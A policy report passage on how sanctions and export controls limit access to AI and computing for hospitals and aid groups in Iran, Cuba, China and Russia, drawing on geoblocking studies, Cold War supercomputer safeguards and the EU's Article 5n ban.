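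An AI exemption would face the same risk if a rival could pay for the exempted services only from restricted funds, like the Iranian oil money in Qatar. A health ministry could agree to an inflated price for a diagnostic service and have the seller return part of it in cash. The risk is much smaller when a hospital pays from its ordinary budget, because the government would only get back money it was already free to spend.

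## Internet services: companies that block more than the law requires

The United States has given internet companies standing permission to serve people in Iran and Cuba, because it wants them to be able to communicate beyond their governments' control. Many companies refuse to serve them anyway, even though an email account doesn't require the bank, insurer and carrier that a shipment of medicine to Iran does, and a free account doesn't require a payment. AI providers also deliver hosted models over the internet and face the same sanctions, so the record of these companies is probably the best guide to how an AI provider would treat a humanitarian exemption.

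### The licence for Iranian communications

In 2014 OFAC issued General License D-1, which let American companies supply Iranians with certain services, software and devices for "personal communications". OFAC left the license unchanged for more than eight years (Gibson Dunn, 2022). It issued a broader replacement in September 2022, while Iranians were protesting over the death of Mahsa Amini and their government was shutting down the internet.

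OFAC's *General License D-2* dropped the word "personal". It also expanded the list of examples, which already included email, chat and blogging, to cover social media, collaboration platforms, video conferencing, online games, e-learning, automated translation and web maps. In May 2024 OFAC moved these terms into its permanent regulations on Iran, with some changes. The licence for communications was not among the five that the Treasury suspended in August 2026.

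A company that wants to sell video consultation software to a clinic in Shiraz first has to decide whether the software serves "the exchange of communications over the internet". Video conferencing is on the list of examples, which OFAC (2024) has explained is not exhaustive. Office software such as word processors also qualifies, but payroll software does not. Each program in a bundle has to qualify separately.

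The company then has to check that the program's export classification qualifies, meaning that it is either absent from the Commerce Control List or on it only as mass-market encryption software. It also has to check the customer, because the licence doesn't cover people and organisations whose assets the United States has blocked or, with limited exceptions, the Iranian government. A private clinic could therefore buy the program, but a state university's hospital probably could not.

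The clinic's final problem is payment. An American bank is allowed to process the payment but not to debit or credit an Iranian account, so the money has to come through a bank in a third country. Many of those banks refuse even payments for medicine.

OFAC has tried to limit how much checking companies must do. A cloud provider whose foreign customers serve Iranians can rely on information it gets in the ordinary course of business. If the customer's service is clearly a permitted one, such as a news site, OFAC does not generally expect the provider to find out who ultimately uses it.

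### Does the licence cover an AI assistant?

OFAC's 2024 guidance does not mention AI assistants, so a provider would have to argue from the examples it gives. If an Iranian doctor uses a model to translate a patient's letter, the provider can cite the example of automated translation. If she asks it which antibiotic to prescribe, the argument is weaker because she isn't communicating with another person. But OFAC allows web maps, and someone looking up a street on one isn't communicating with another person either. A hospital system that uses AI to order stock and schedule nurses looks more like payroll software.

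The licence also covers cloud services that support other permitted transactions, and OFAC's examples include sales of medicine and medical devices. TSRA may not protect a diagnostic program that runs on its maker's computers, but this licence could. The maker would argue that the hosted part supports a lawful sale of a device. If a hospital subscribes only to a general-purpose assistant, there is no such sale for the service to support.

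A provider that is still unsure can ask OFAC for an interpretation or apply for a specific licence, though these have been harder to get for Iran since September 2026. OFAC could settle the question for every provider by adding AI assistants to its examples or stating that they don't qualify.

### GitHub gets its own licence

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service on which programmers store and share code, restricted its Iranian users in July 2019, citing American sanctions. About 18 months later, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had obtained permission to resume service in Iran, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a licence covering all its services there, free and paid, for individuals and organisations.

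D-1 was in force throughout, but it isn't clear that GitHub was being too cautious, because many of its customers write commercial software, which is hard to describe as personal communication. GitHub's specific licence didn't cover competitors with the same doubt, and a small competitor might not have thought Iranian customers worth the legal fees of applying for its own.

Digital-rights groups objected that such restrictions helped the Iranian government. When foreign services withdraw, Iranians have to rely largely on domestic ones that the state can monitor and censor, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021). The same risk could arise with medical AI if doctors who can't get a foreign assistant enter patients' details into a domestic one.

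### Counting the websites that refuse a country

*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) was the first large count of websites that refuse visitors based on their country. The researchers took the 10,000 most popular sites and removed sensitive ones, including pornography and sites that governments were known to censor, which left 8,003. They then requested each site from 177 countries, using the home connections of people who had installed a free VPN (a program that routes internet traffic through another computer). When a page gave the visitor's location as the reason for refusal, they requested the site 20 more times from that country. They counted the site as blocked there only if at least 80% of the attempts returned the same page.

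They found 100 sites that blocked at least one country. Of these, 71 blocked Syria, 67 blocked Iran, 66 blocked Cuba, and 66 blocked Sudan. China and Nigeria came next, each blocked by only 11.

Google alone accounted for more than half of the blocks in each of the four worst-affected countries. It refused these countries access to any site on App Engine, its hosting service, because of how it interpreted American regulations. A site's owner might have been willing to serve Cubans without knowing that Google was blocking them. Likewise, a company that builds medical software on a hosted AI model can't offer that software anywhere the model's provider refuses to serve.

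The researchers also obtained data from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages on behalf of millions of sites. In July 2018, 16.5% of its enterprise customers blocked North Korea, 15.6% blocked Iran and 13.6% blocked Sudan, but only 4.9% blocked Russia and 3.1% blocked China. McDonald and colleagues inferred that sanctions were the main motive, since North Korea has few internet users and almost no international commerce. Fear of hackers could also explain why customers blocked North Korea, but it would not explain why they blocked Sudan.

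This is good evidence that sanctions led companies to block, but it doesn't show how often the law required them to. Some of the Sudanese blocks were probably unnecessary. Washington revoked most of its trade embargo on Sudan in October 2017, though some export controls remained, and the blocking rules were still in place nine months later.

A second study, of Cuba, came closer to separating blocking required by law from blocking done out of caution. For *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (2024), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested 10,093 sites in May 2023 from a home connection in Cuba and from computers in the United States and Britain. Of the 6,396 sites that worked in the American and British tests, 546, or about 8.5%, refused the Cuban connection. To exclude censorship by the Cuban government, the researchers traced where failed connections stopped. They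 attributed 14 further cases to the government because those connections failed inside Cuba's own network.

The 2018 study found far fewer blocks in Cuba than the 2024 study, but it counted only explicit blocking messages from a few large hosting and content delivery companies. The 2024 study also counted connections that failed without such a message, so the difference between the totals does not show that blocking increased.

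Ablove and colleagues then compared the blocked services with what American law allowed. A general licence of 2010 let companies offer Cubans free internet services, and in 2015 OFAC extended it to paid ones. Certain Cuban officials may use free services but not buy paid ones. Another general licence allows online courses up to undergraduate level. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi conclude in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (2024) that no free website should have to block all of Cuba.

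Many companies blocked more than the law required. The researchers looked at the kinds of service that Washington says it wants Cubans to have, such as communication tools, education and information technology. Among the sites offering these services that blocked Cuba, 44% had a free version and blocked that too. They included Zoom, the video-conferencing service, and Codecademy, which teaches programming.

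The 44% figure only roughly measures excess caution. A site may block Cuba because of copyright or concern about attacks, and only about 31% of the 546 sites mentioned complying with sanctions in their terms or policies. Some advanced encryption software also remains forbidden even when it is free. Oppenheimer and colleagues' case is strongest for bioRxiv, a free archive of life-science papers run by a non-profit research institution. They could think of no circumstance in which sanctions should apply to it, yet it blocked everyone in Cuba, which has an active cancer-research programme.

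Users usually could not tell what had happened, because 88% of the blocking sites gave no useful explanation. A Cuban doctor who sees only an error message can't tell whether the cause is a company's decision, government censorship or a bad connection, so she doesn't know whom to ask for access.

### Which countries AI companies leave out

OpenAI lists the countries where developers may use its models. In June 2026 the list left out Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria, Russia and China. OpenAI gives no reasons and warns that it may suspend accounts used outside the listed countries. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes neither China nor Cuba. In 2025 Anthropic also left out Iran, North Korea, Syria and Russia, and Google's list for developers using Gemini left out all six countries.

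American law does not fully explain these lists. The United States has no general embargo on China or Russia, and it ended most of its economic sanctions on Syria in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are also subject to the same law, but OpenAI serves Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while Anthropic's list of supported countries includes none of them. If OpenAI can lawfully serve these countries, Anthropic must have a reason other than a legal ban for leaving them out.

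Anthropic has explained its policy in more detail than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The company said that Chinese businesses had been getting around its restrictions through subsidiaries in other countries. From September 2025 it therefore refused to serve any organisation controlled from an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

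Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help the intelligence services. It also said these companies might distil its models and use them to compete with American and allied businesses. The rule serves both security and commercial interests, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to it.

Anthropic's announcement contains no exception for medicine. Under its ownership rule, a cancer clinic in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Shanghai hospital company owned 60% of it, even if all the clinic's patients were Singaporean. OFAC has a similar rule, which blocks companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties, but it starts from named people and organisations rather than from every company in a country, as Anthropic's does.

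### Why refuse everyone?

A company can usually identify a visitor's country from their internet address. To find out whether the visitor works for the Iranian government or holds a senior post in Cuba's Communist Party, it needs documents and someone to check them. Even simple checks exclude people whom no government has barred. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* states that users of Claude's website must be physically in a supported place and have a phone number from one. A French aid doctor working in Tehran doesn't meet the first requirement, and an Iranian doctor visiting Paris with only her Iranian phone doesn't meet the second.

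Oppenheimer and colleagues give the example of an email company that receives an application from Cuba's leader, Miguel Díaz-Canel. The law allows the company to give him a free account but not to sell him a paid one. If Washington later withdrew the permission for free accounts, the company would have to find his account. The company can instead block Cuba altogether and avoid designing a system for rules that may change. In May 2024 OFAC told companies that they could reasonably rely on what customers tell them in the ordinary course of business, which should make checking easier. The Cuban measurements predate that guidance, so they can't show whether it helped.

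The risk of punishment seems small for free services. Ablove and colleagues found no case in which American authorities had penalised a company for providing one in Cuba. But a company also gains very little by taking the risk. If 500 Iranian doctors each paid $20 a month for an AI assistant, the company would receive $120,000 a year, which a compliance officer and some legal advice could easily use up. If the doctors used a free version, the company would have the same costs and no subscription income.

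Blocking a country, by contrast, takes a few clicks. From April to August 2018, Cloudflare accidentally gave all its customers a country-blocking tool meant only for enterprise accounts, and by July many non-enterprise customers were using it. Sometimes a provider wants to keep serving most of its users but can't separate them from the rest quickly enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the aftermath of a June 2026 American order that led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide.

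Blocking a country reduces leakage by making casual misuse harder and mass registration more expensive. But it is least effective against the users who worry governments most. A weapons laboratory or an AI company can rent a foreign internet address or set up a subsidiary abroad, as Anthropic's own account confirms. A hospital is less likely to run its cancer diagnoses through a disguised connection that breaks the provider's terms and could fail at any moment.

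### What is known about the harm

There seems to be very little evidence on how blocking by AI companies affects doctors, medical researchers or aid groups in these countries, and the evidence about other online services is also thin. Ablove and colleagues questioned ten Cubans, reached through personal contacts and non-governmental organisations, five of whom were software developers or network administrators. The respondents said that blocking did the most damage to their careers, online learning and ability to stay up to date. Nine of the ten used tools to get around the blocks, but one respondent said that this was illegal in Cuba, and another said that it made their connection slower and more expensive. The group is too small and technically skilled to represent Cuban doctors, who may find the blocks harder to evade.

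The Internet Society argues that sanctions have left Iranian networks without good security software and pushed users towards unsafe free VPNs. It cites a 2023 hack of the company TAPSI and a 2024 breach of judiciary records. These incidents don't establish that sanctions were the cause, because attackers breach well-protected networks too. Hospitals also hold sensitive records and could suffer similar breaches.

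The loss from a blocked AI assistant depends on what a doctor can use instead. Seven of the ten Cubans knew of no local alternative to the online services they had lost. Anyone can now download the weights of capable Chinese AI models, though a hospital needs suitable computers and staff to run them. Researchers could ask doctors in Tehran and Havana which models they had tried to use, what they used instead and whether this changed a patient's treatment. Without a survey of this kind, nobody can say whether the blocks slightly inconvenience patients or prevent correct diagnoses.

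## Supercomputers sold for weather forecasting

During and after the Cold War, the United States let several countries it did not fully trust buy restricted computers under terms that included checks on who logged in and what they ran. These sales are the nearest precedent for exempting computing power from restrictions based on its purpose. A government could afford the checks because supercomputers cost millions of dollars. Internet companies block whole countries partly because checking a user costs more than the user would ever pay.

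Western governments had argued about computer sales to Moscow since at least the 1970s. According to GAO, the US Commerce Department licensed five systems for export to the Soviet Union in 1970. The systems collected seismic data and were used mainly in geophysical exploration. A British MP asked whether President Nixon wanted Britain to insist on inspecting two advanced computers it planned to sell to the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1971). The Carter administration later refused to license the sale of a large American computer, the Cyber 76, to Moscow. Time reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model to decipher codes and analyse tracking reports on Russian submarines.

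### A Cray for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India asked for at least two supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. India was not an American rival, but its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union, and it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days had passed.

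The same computer could help design nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington feared that its technology would reach Moscow. They wanted Americans to operate it and make surprise inspections, which India rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. They kept the details secret, but the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. In a March 1987 letter published by the National Security Archive (1987), President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards were a satisfactory basis for the sale.

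India wanted the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but Washington would release only the X-MP/14, which had one. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). Selling the smaller model therefore did little to protect Cray's technology, but it limited how much computing power anyone could misuse.

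The weather centre in Delhi, NCMRWF, dedicated its Cray in March 1989, more than three years after the deadlock began.

### Guards, passwords and logs

The Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996), and the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. The Commerce Department's standard conditions from the 2000s, in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, give a fuller idea of what supervision involved, although India's agreement may have differed.

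Under the standard plan, the buyer had to keep the computer in a secure building, monitor it around the clock and get American permission before moving or upgrading it. The buyer's security staff vetted each user, changed passwords at unpredictable intervals and removed any program that broke the licence conditions. Nobody could run programs from another site without Commerce's approval. The buyer also had to keep usage logs for at least two years, and American inspectors could come at short notice to read them and analyse the programs.

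When IBM sold supercomputers to China's weather service, the US government required an American citizen to check the logs. IBM gave the job to Zaphiris Christidis, an employee who was already in Beijing tuning the machines. He told The Next Platform that the logs recorded each program's name and how long it ran. Since nobody would give a weapons program a name that revealed its purpose, he sorted the jobs by user and application, looked for anything unusual and wrote a report for the government every three months.

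Supervision could also exclude the computer's intended users. Tech Monitor reported that the Hong Kong Observatory had to put its Cray behind a glass wall, film it 24 hours a day and admit only a few officers with security clearance. The rules barred Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in weather forecasting, from using it. Similar rules at a hospital could exclude the cancer specialist who most needed the machine.

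### Did supervision prevent misuse?

The best evidence that the safeguards worked is a May 1992 report in the Times of India. It said that scientists had tried to use the weather Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, writes that Cray cited such reports as proof that its safeguards worked. The story is fairly credible because the Indian press was attacking American high-handedness and had no reason to exaggerate how well the safeguards worked. But it covers only a failed attempt, and a successful one would probably not have reached the newspapers.

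Christidis said he never saw anything remotely suspicious in Beijing. He had access to all the logs, but a program's name and running time don't prove what it calculated, and he worked for the company that hoped to sell China its next machine. Still, a weapons laboratory would have been foolish to use a computer whose logs went to Washington when China had supercomputers of its own. A more realistic risk was that China would run its forecasts on the IBM machines and keep its own for secret work. When India bought its first Cray, it had no comparable machine to free for such work.

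The best-documented breaches involved computers sold without this supervision. In 1996 Washington stopped requiring licences for mid-range supercomputers going to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India, and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. According to the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against nuclear proliferation, the American manufacturer Silicon Graphics then shipped supercomputers without the required licences to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that a military user in China also received an unlicensed machine in 1997.

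Congress responded by requiring Commerce to check every such computer after delivery. In the first year, American companies exported 390 to the countries of concern. Commerce completed checks on 103 of the 199 outside China, but on only one of the 191 in China. Beijing allowed no checks before June 1998. Even after that, it treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that its own ministries do the checking, according to *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, a report by a US House committee.

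All 104 completed checking visits were favourable, but an unfinished one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. GAO concluded that such visits could detect physical diversion but did not verify what the computers were doing. Somebody had to read the logs to verify that, which was feasible for a few weather computers but much harder for several hundred machines a year.

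### The computers India built instead

India also wanted a Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million machine in about 1990, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it from helping India's nuclear and missile programmes. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Three months later, according to Auerbach, the computer was still in Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where the company used its components to test replacement parts.

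By then India had its own supercomputer, the PARAM. India had founded a development centre, C-DAC, in November 1987, a month after settling for the smaller Cray for weather forecasting. With $10 million of government money, C-DAC built the PARAM within three years by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. Each PARAM cost about $350,000. Buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia, and the United States had no control over how any buyer used the machine.

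Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had tried to buy, but an engineer who had helped adapt the weather centre's forecasting program for the PARAM said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of C-DAC disputed his account. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also found that India's supercomputers lagged well behind American ones. In 1996 even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own machine, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work.

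Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, argued that India's need to build its own computer showed that the American refusal was right. He compared the refusal to not selling an assault rifle to someone who can make a pistol. Cray's representative said that Washington had in effect created competition for American manufacturers, because India could now buy a cheaper machine without spending foreign currency.

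Both were partly right. Refusing sales probably left India with worse computers for some years. But more generous sales under supervision would not have stopped India's weapons scientists from wanting their own computers, because the safeguards barred them from using the supervised ones. Martin and Raghuram write that the nuclear centre and a defence research group built supercomputers because they could not use the Cray. The refusal to sell the Bangalore machine mainly affected a civilian institute and gave Indian manufacturers one more potential customer.

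### Why the controls faded

American export rules measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 a civilian buyer in China or India needed a licence for anything above 7,000 MTOPS. The government raised the threshold to 12,300 in July 1999 and, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), to 190,000 in January 2002. The threshold had risen 27-fold in six years. Over that period, ordinary business servers were becoming as fast as the supercomputers the rules were meant to restrict.

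Each increase reduced the number of machines that needed supervision. GAO found that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the first large change. Commerce warned that rising power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit every computer the law covered. GAO's auditors were not convinced, and complained that Commerce could not say when this would happen and that nobody had assessed what rivals could do with the faster machines before allowing their export.

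A buyer could also get around the threshold by building a cluster from computers that were each below it. The PARAM had shown how to do this with parts that anyone could buy. Christidis said American reviewers watched for supercomputers with a proprietary interconnect, the network that joins the processors, but that a cluster with an off-the-shelf interconnect could supposedly pass review. People at Cray told The Next Platform that this had been true two or three years earlier but was changing.

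A fixed performance threshold quickly becomes obsolete. The Cray that the Indian weather centre bought in 2017 was about 97,000 times as fast as the one it bought in 2001. The limit the US government announced in January 2025 for small orders of AI chips was also a fixed amount of processing performance, so a buyer would have reached it with fewer chips as each generation became faster.

In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with any application to sell a high-performance computer to a country in the group where the United States had placed China in 1996. Officials who wanted to supervise AI chips in a Chinese hospital could therefore use an existing procedure.

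### Supervising AI chips

Monitoring AI chips would take many more inspectors than monitoring a Cray supercomputer. A Cray was a large installation that depended on its maker for maintenance, so the buyer could hardly move it unnoticed. Manufacturers sell AI chips by the million, and two people with a van could move a server that holds eight of them.

If a resident inspector costs $200,000 a year, that is 1% of the price of India's $20 million Cray, but two-thirds of the price of a $300,000 AI server. One inspector could cover several hospitals by reading their logs remotely, but would then have to trust that the hospitals had not altered the logs.

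Weather forecasting is also unusually easy to supervise. A forecasting centre runs much the same programs at the same times every day, so a missile simulation might stand out. An inspector would have trouble identifying an unusual job at a research hospital, which might analyse scans in the morning, search for drug molecules in the afternoon and train a new model overnight.

### Could the chip replace the inspector?

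Some researchers and politicians want to build the monitoring into the chip. The simplest version checks location. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Such a check could reveal that a hospital's server had been moved from Shanghai to another region, but it probably could not determine whether the server was in the hospital or in a military institute across the street.

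Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a more ambitious design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, would let others verify what the chip had done and could block uses that broke agreed rules. In principle, this could replace the guard at the door and the employee who reads the logs.

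The design was still a proposal in April 2025, and Aarne and Petrie describe serious obstacles. Existing commercial security hardware would often be too weak, because its designers did not expect a government to attack it. Physical defences against tampering are also less mature than cryptography.

The buyer would also have to trust the monitor. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the monitor together, or each build one and require the two to agree. Either approach would require a level of cooperation that Washington and Beijing did not reach in the 1990s even for visits to ordinary computers.

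Aarne and Petrie's system is also better suited to watching large projects than hospitals. They suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random, to see whether it was tampered with during manufacture. The tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if an attacker had compromised 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if the attacker needed just 100. They accept that small amounts of computing would escape the system, because their main concern is the most powerful AI models.

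American licensing had not adopted anything like this by August 2026. In its instructions for AI chip license applications, BIS asked for a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance, but did not mention built-in monitoring.

Even a tamper-proof monitor could not easily show whether a chip was being used for medicine. Training a model to find tumours in scans involves much the same arithmetic as training one to find tanks in satellite photographs, so a count of the chip's operations would not reveal which kind of image it was processing.

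One solution would be a chip that runs only approved software. This could work for a hospital that uses a finished diagnostic program, since the supplier could sign the program digitally. But the program might serve that hospital just as well on an ordinary computer or in a scanner. A cancer institute that develops its own models changes its software constantly, and somebody would have to approve each version. The training data would also have to be checked, because the same program could be trained to recognise tanks instead of tumours. That data would include patients' records, which the institute could hardly show to an American inspector.

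A limit on how many chips can work together would be easier to enforce, because enforcers wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing. A hospital could still run and adapt modest models, but combining many hospitals' chips to train a frontier model would be hard. The limit would not stop the army from borrowing one hospital's server to run a model that someone else had trained.

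## Russia: the European ban on AI services and its humanitarian exceptions

In October 2025 the European Union adopted its 19th package of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, which banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russian organisations from 25 November. European officials now decide case by case whether a Russian hospital may use a European AI model, much as American officials once decided whether a foreign weather service could have a supercomputer. The ban has humanitarian exceptions, but the EU wrote most of them for earlier bans on services such as accounting and engineering, and some suit AI better than others.

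### What the EU banned

The ban is in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the main EU law restricting trade with Russia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2025), a draft dated 14 October, forbids "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and inference means running a model to get answers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the wording in January 2026 in *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers for companies.

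The Commission defines access to a model as a service in which a provider hosts the model and the customer sends it questions or data. Its examples include models that write text, make images, translate, transcribe speech or write computer code. A platform is the computing power and software that a customer needs to train, adapt or run its own model. A separate clause bans high-performance computing, including rented AI chips and time on supercomputers.

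The ban clearly covers hosted models and remote computing, but probably not model weights that a European company has published for anyone to download. A Russian hospital could run those on its own computers without further service from the company. The phrase "access to models" is broad enough to leave some doubt, but the Commission's examples concern models that a provider hosts. *EU Sanctions Update*, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, likewise describes delivery over the cloud or "similar technical means".

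The same reasoning would let a company sell the hospital a tumour-marking program to install on the hospital's computers, unless a separate export ban covered it. If the company kept the program on its own server and the hospital uploaded its scans, the company would need a licence. This is odd, because the company has more control over a program on its own server. The installed program would be harder to maintain. It could receive automatic updates, but a technician who helped the hospital repair it would be providing IT consultancy, which Article 5n also bans without a licence.

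Medical test results seem to be outside the ban. Article 5n covers technical testing, but the definition the Commission uses excludes medical tests. A Russian hospital could therefore send tissue samples to a pathologist in Vienna, who might examine them with an AI model and send back a diagnosis without giving the hospital access to the model. She might still need a licence if the hospital counted as part of the Russian government, because the October package requires one for almost any service to the government.

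Providing an AI service for free would not make it lawful. The Commission takes the view that the ban on legal advice covers free advice, and Article 5n has no separate rule for free AI services. The ban also applies to EU citizens anywhere in the world, so a Bulgarian engineer who ran AI models for a Moscow hospital could break it.

### Who can use European AI without a licence

Private individuals in Russia can still use European AI services, because the ban covers only services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. This applies whatever their job. A missile engineer may use a European chatbot at home, and on the Commission's reading he could also rent AI chips for himself. If he were acting for his employer, the provider would be breaking the regulation, which also forbids serving such organisations indirectly, but providers will often be unable to tell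 whom he is acting for.

Foreign subsidiaries of Russian companies may also buy AI services, as long as the Russian parent is not the real beneficiary. If a Moscow hospital group owned a clinic in Belgrade, a European company could supply the clinic with AI for its own patients, but not for doctors in Moscow. Anthropic's stricter ownership rule would exclude the clinic regardless of how it used the service.

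Russian organisations can get AI services only if the provider obtains a specific licence from an EU member state. Article 5n lets a national authority grant one if the service is necessary for humanitarian purposes, or for the continuous operation of infrastructure, hardware or software critical for human health. Other grounds include the work of certain international organisations in Russia and services for Russian companies that European or allied companies own or control.

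### Four Russian users

The table shows how these rules apply to a hosted AI model. The Commission lets each member state decide which documents to require, so the last column is an inference from the conditions in the regulation.

| User | Does the provider need a licence? | What an authority would probably want to see |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor using a chatbot on her own account | No | Nothing, but the provider must not knowingly serve her hospital through her |
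| A private cancer hospital | Yes | What the service would do for patients, why they need it, who could log in and who owns the hospital |
| An aid group's Russian office | Probably not if it is a branch of a European charity; yes if it is a separate Russian organisation | The office's registration papers, a description of its aid work and a list of staff who would use the model |
| A laboratory testing samples in an epidemic | Yes | Evidence of the outbreak, the planned analysis, any military links and the date by which the laboratory needs results |

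The doctor's main problem may be paying. The October package generally forbids EU companies to issue payment cards to people living in Russia, and it forbids those operating outside Russia to connect to Mir, the Russian card system. She might therefore have to use a free version, if the provider has not blocked the whole country.

The private hospital has a harder legal problem, because treating its ordinary patients may not count as a humanitarian purpose. The regulation's examples are deliveries of medical supplies and food, the movement of aid workers, and evacuations. Elsewhere, the same law lists medical purposes separately from humanitarian ones. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), adopted in April, lets authorities license certain pipes, pumps and drilling equipment for "medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for humanitarian purposes". A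 cautious official could conclude that "humanitarian purposes" alone does not include running a hospital, which would leave the ban on AI services without the general medical exception that applies to drilling equipment.

The hospital could instead argue that it needs the service to keep a critical system running. That argument would work well if its radiotherapy planning already depended on a European AI service, but a hospital that wanted to start using AI would have no existing operation to continue. A hospital owned by a German company would have a clearer case, because authorities can license services for the exclusive use of European-owned companies in Russia. A Russian-owned children's hospital could not use this ground, regardless of its patients' medical needs.

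A cancer institute that wanted to develop new diagnostic models would have an even weaker case. The October package also restricted business with companies in Russia's special economic zones, but the Council let authorities license exceptions to that restriction for medical research and drug development. Article 5n has no such ground. It does have one for Russians who contribute to international open-source software projects, so an institute that published its code might have more success applying on that basis.

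The wording helps applicants in one respect, because an AI service only has to be "necessary" for humanitarian purposes. Several other exceptions use the term "strictly necessary", which the Commission takes to mean that there is no other way. A hospital should therefore not have to prove that no Chinese model could do the job, though an official might still ask why it needed a European one.

Whether the aid group needs a licence depends on how it registered its office. The Commission treats the foreign branch of a Russian company as Russian, because a branch has no separate legal personality. By the same logic, the Moscow branch of a French charity is French, so the charity can give its staff there the AI tools it uses in Paris. A charity set up by the same people under Russian law would need a licence, though its work would fit the humanitarian ground much better than a private hospital's.

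### Why is there no emergency exemption for AI?

Article 5n automatically exempts some services needed in public health emergencies and natural disasters, or to prevent serious and imminent harm to health, so companies can provide them without applying for permission. The exemption covers satellite images and navigation, construction, engineering, technical testing, and listed business and industrial design software. According to the Commission's table of exceptions and the October draft, it does not cover AI or high-performance computing, so the laboratory could not rely on it for AI services in an epidemic.

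So a European company could lawfully send satellite images of the affected region to the laboratory on the first day of an outbreak, but would have to wait for a licence before letting the laboratory use a model to analyse virus samples. The regulation sets no deadline for the licensing decision. If cases doubled every week, they would grow eightfold during a three-week wait.

The draft's introductory recitals state the general aim of restricting services that enhance Russia's technological capabilities, but they do not explain why AI is left out of the exemption. Military risk alone does not explain the choice, because satellite services are exempt even though the Commission warns that they can help with reconnaissance and targeting. A better security argument is that an account with a general AI model could serve many purposes unrelated to the emergency, whereas a satellite picture of a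 flooded valley has few other uses.

The drafters may also have been thinking mainly of floods and collapsed buildings, where engineers and satellite images are obviously needed. IT consultancy is not exempt either, although a hospital might urgently need a technician after a cyberattack.

The later packages seem to have left the gap in place. In April 2026 the Council added outsourced cybersecurity to the services that Article 5n bans, but did not change the emergency exemption. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* lists no change to AI services in the July package. That package did revise an exception for civilian internet networks in Russia, according to *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues, 2026). Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026)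 describes measures on finance, energy and sport, among others, but none on AI services.

The Council is willing to write very specific exceptions when a member state needs them. It lets authorities license Russian parts for metro trains in Budapest and, since April 2026, in Sofia. Hungary and Bulgaria could ask for these exceptions in the Council, but a Russian laboratory has no representative there.

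The Council could add AI and computing services to the emergency exemption. Regulation 833 already exempts certain industrial goods in health emergencies, provided neither the use nor the user is military, and the Council could attach the same condition to AI. A false claim of an emergency would do less lasting damage with a hosted model than with most goods, because the provider could close the account once it discovered the lie.

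### Getting a licence

European providers typically apply for licences, rather than their Russian customers. A Russian hospital therefore depends on a company that may earn only a few thousand euros a year from it and would have to pay for the paperwork. Overcompliance is likely for the same reason as with medicine for Iran.

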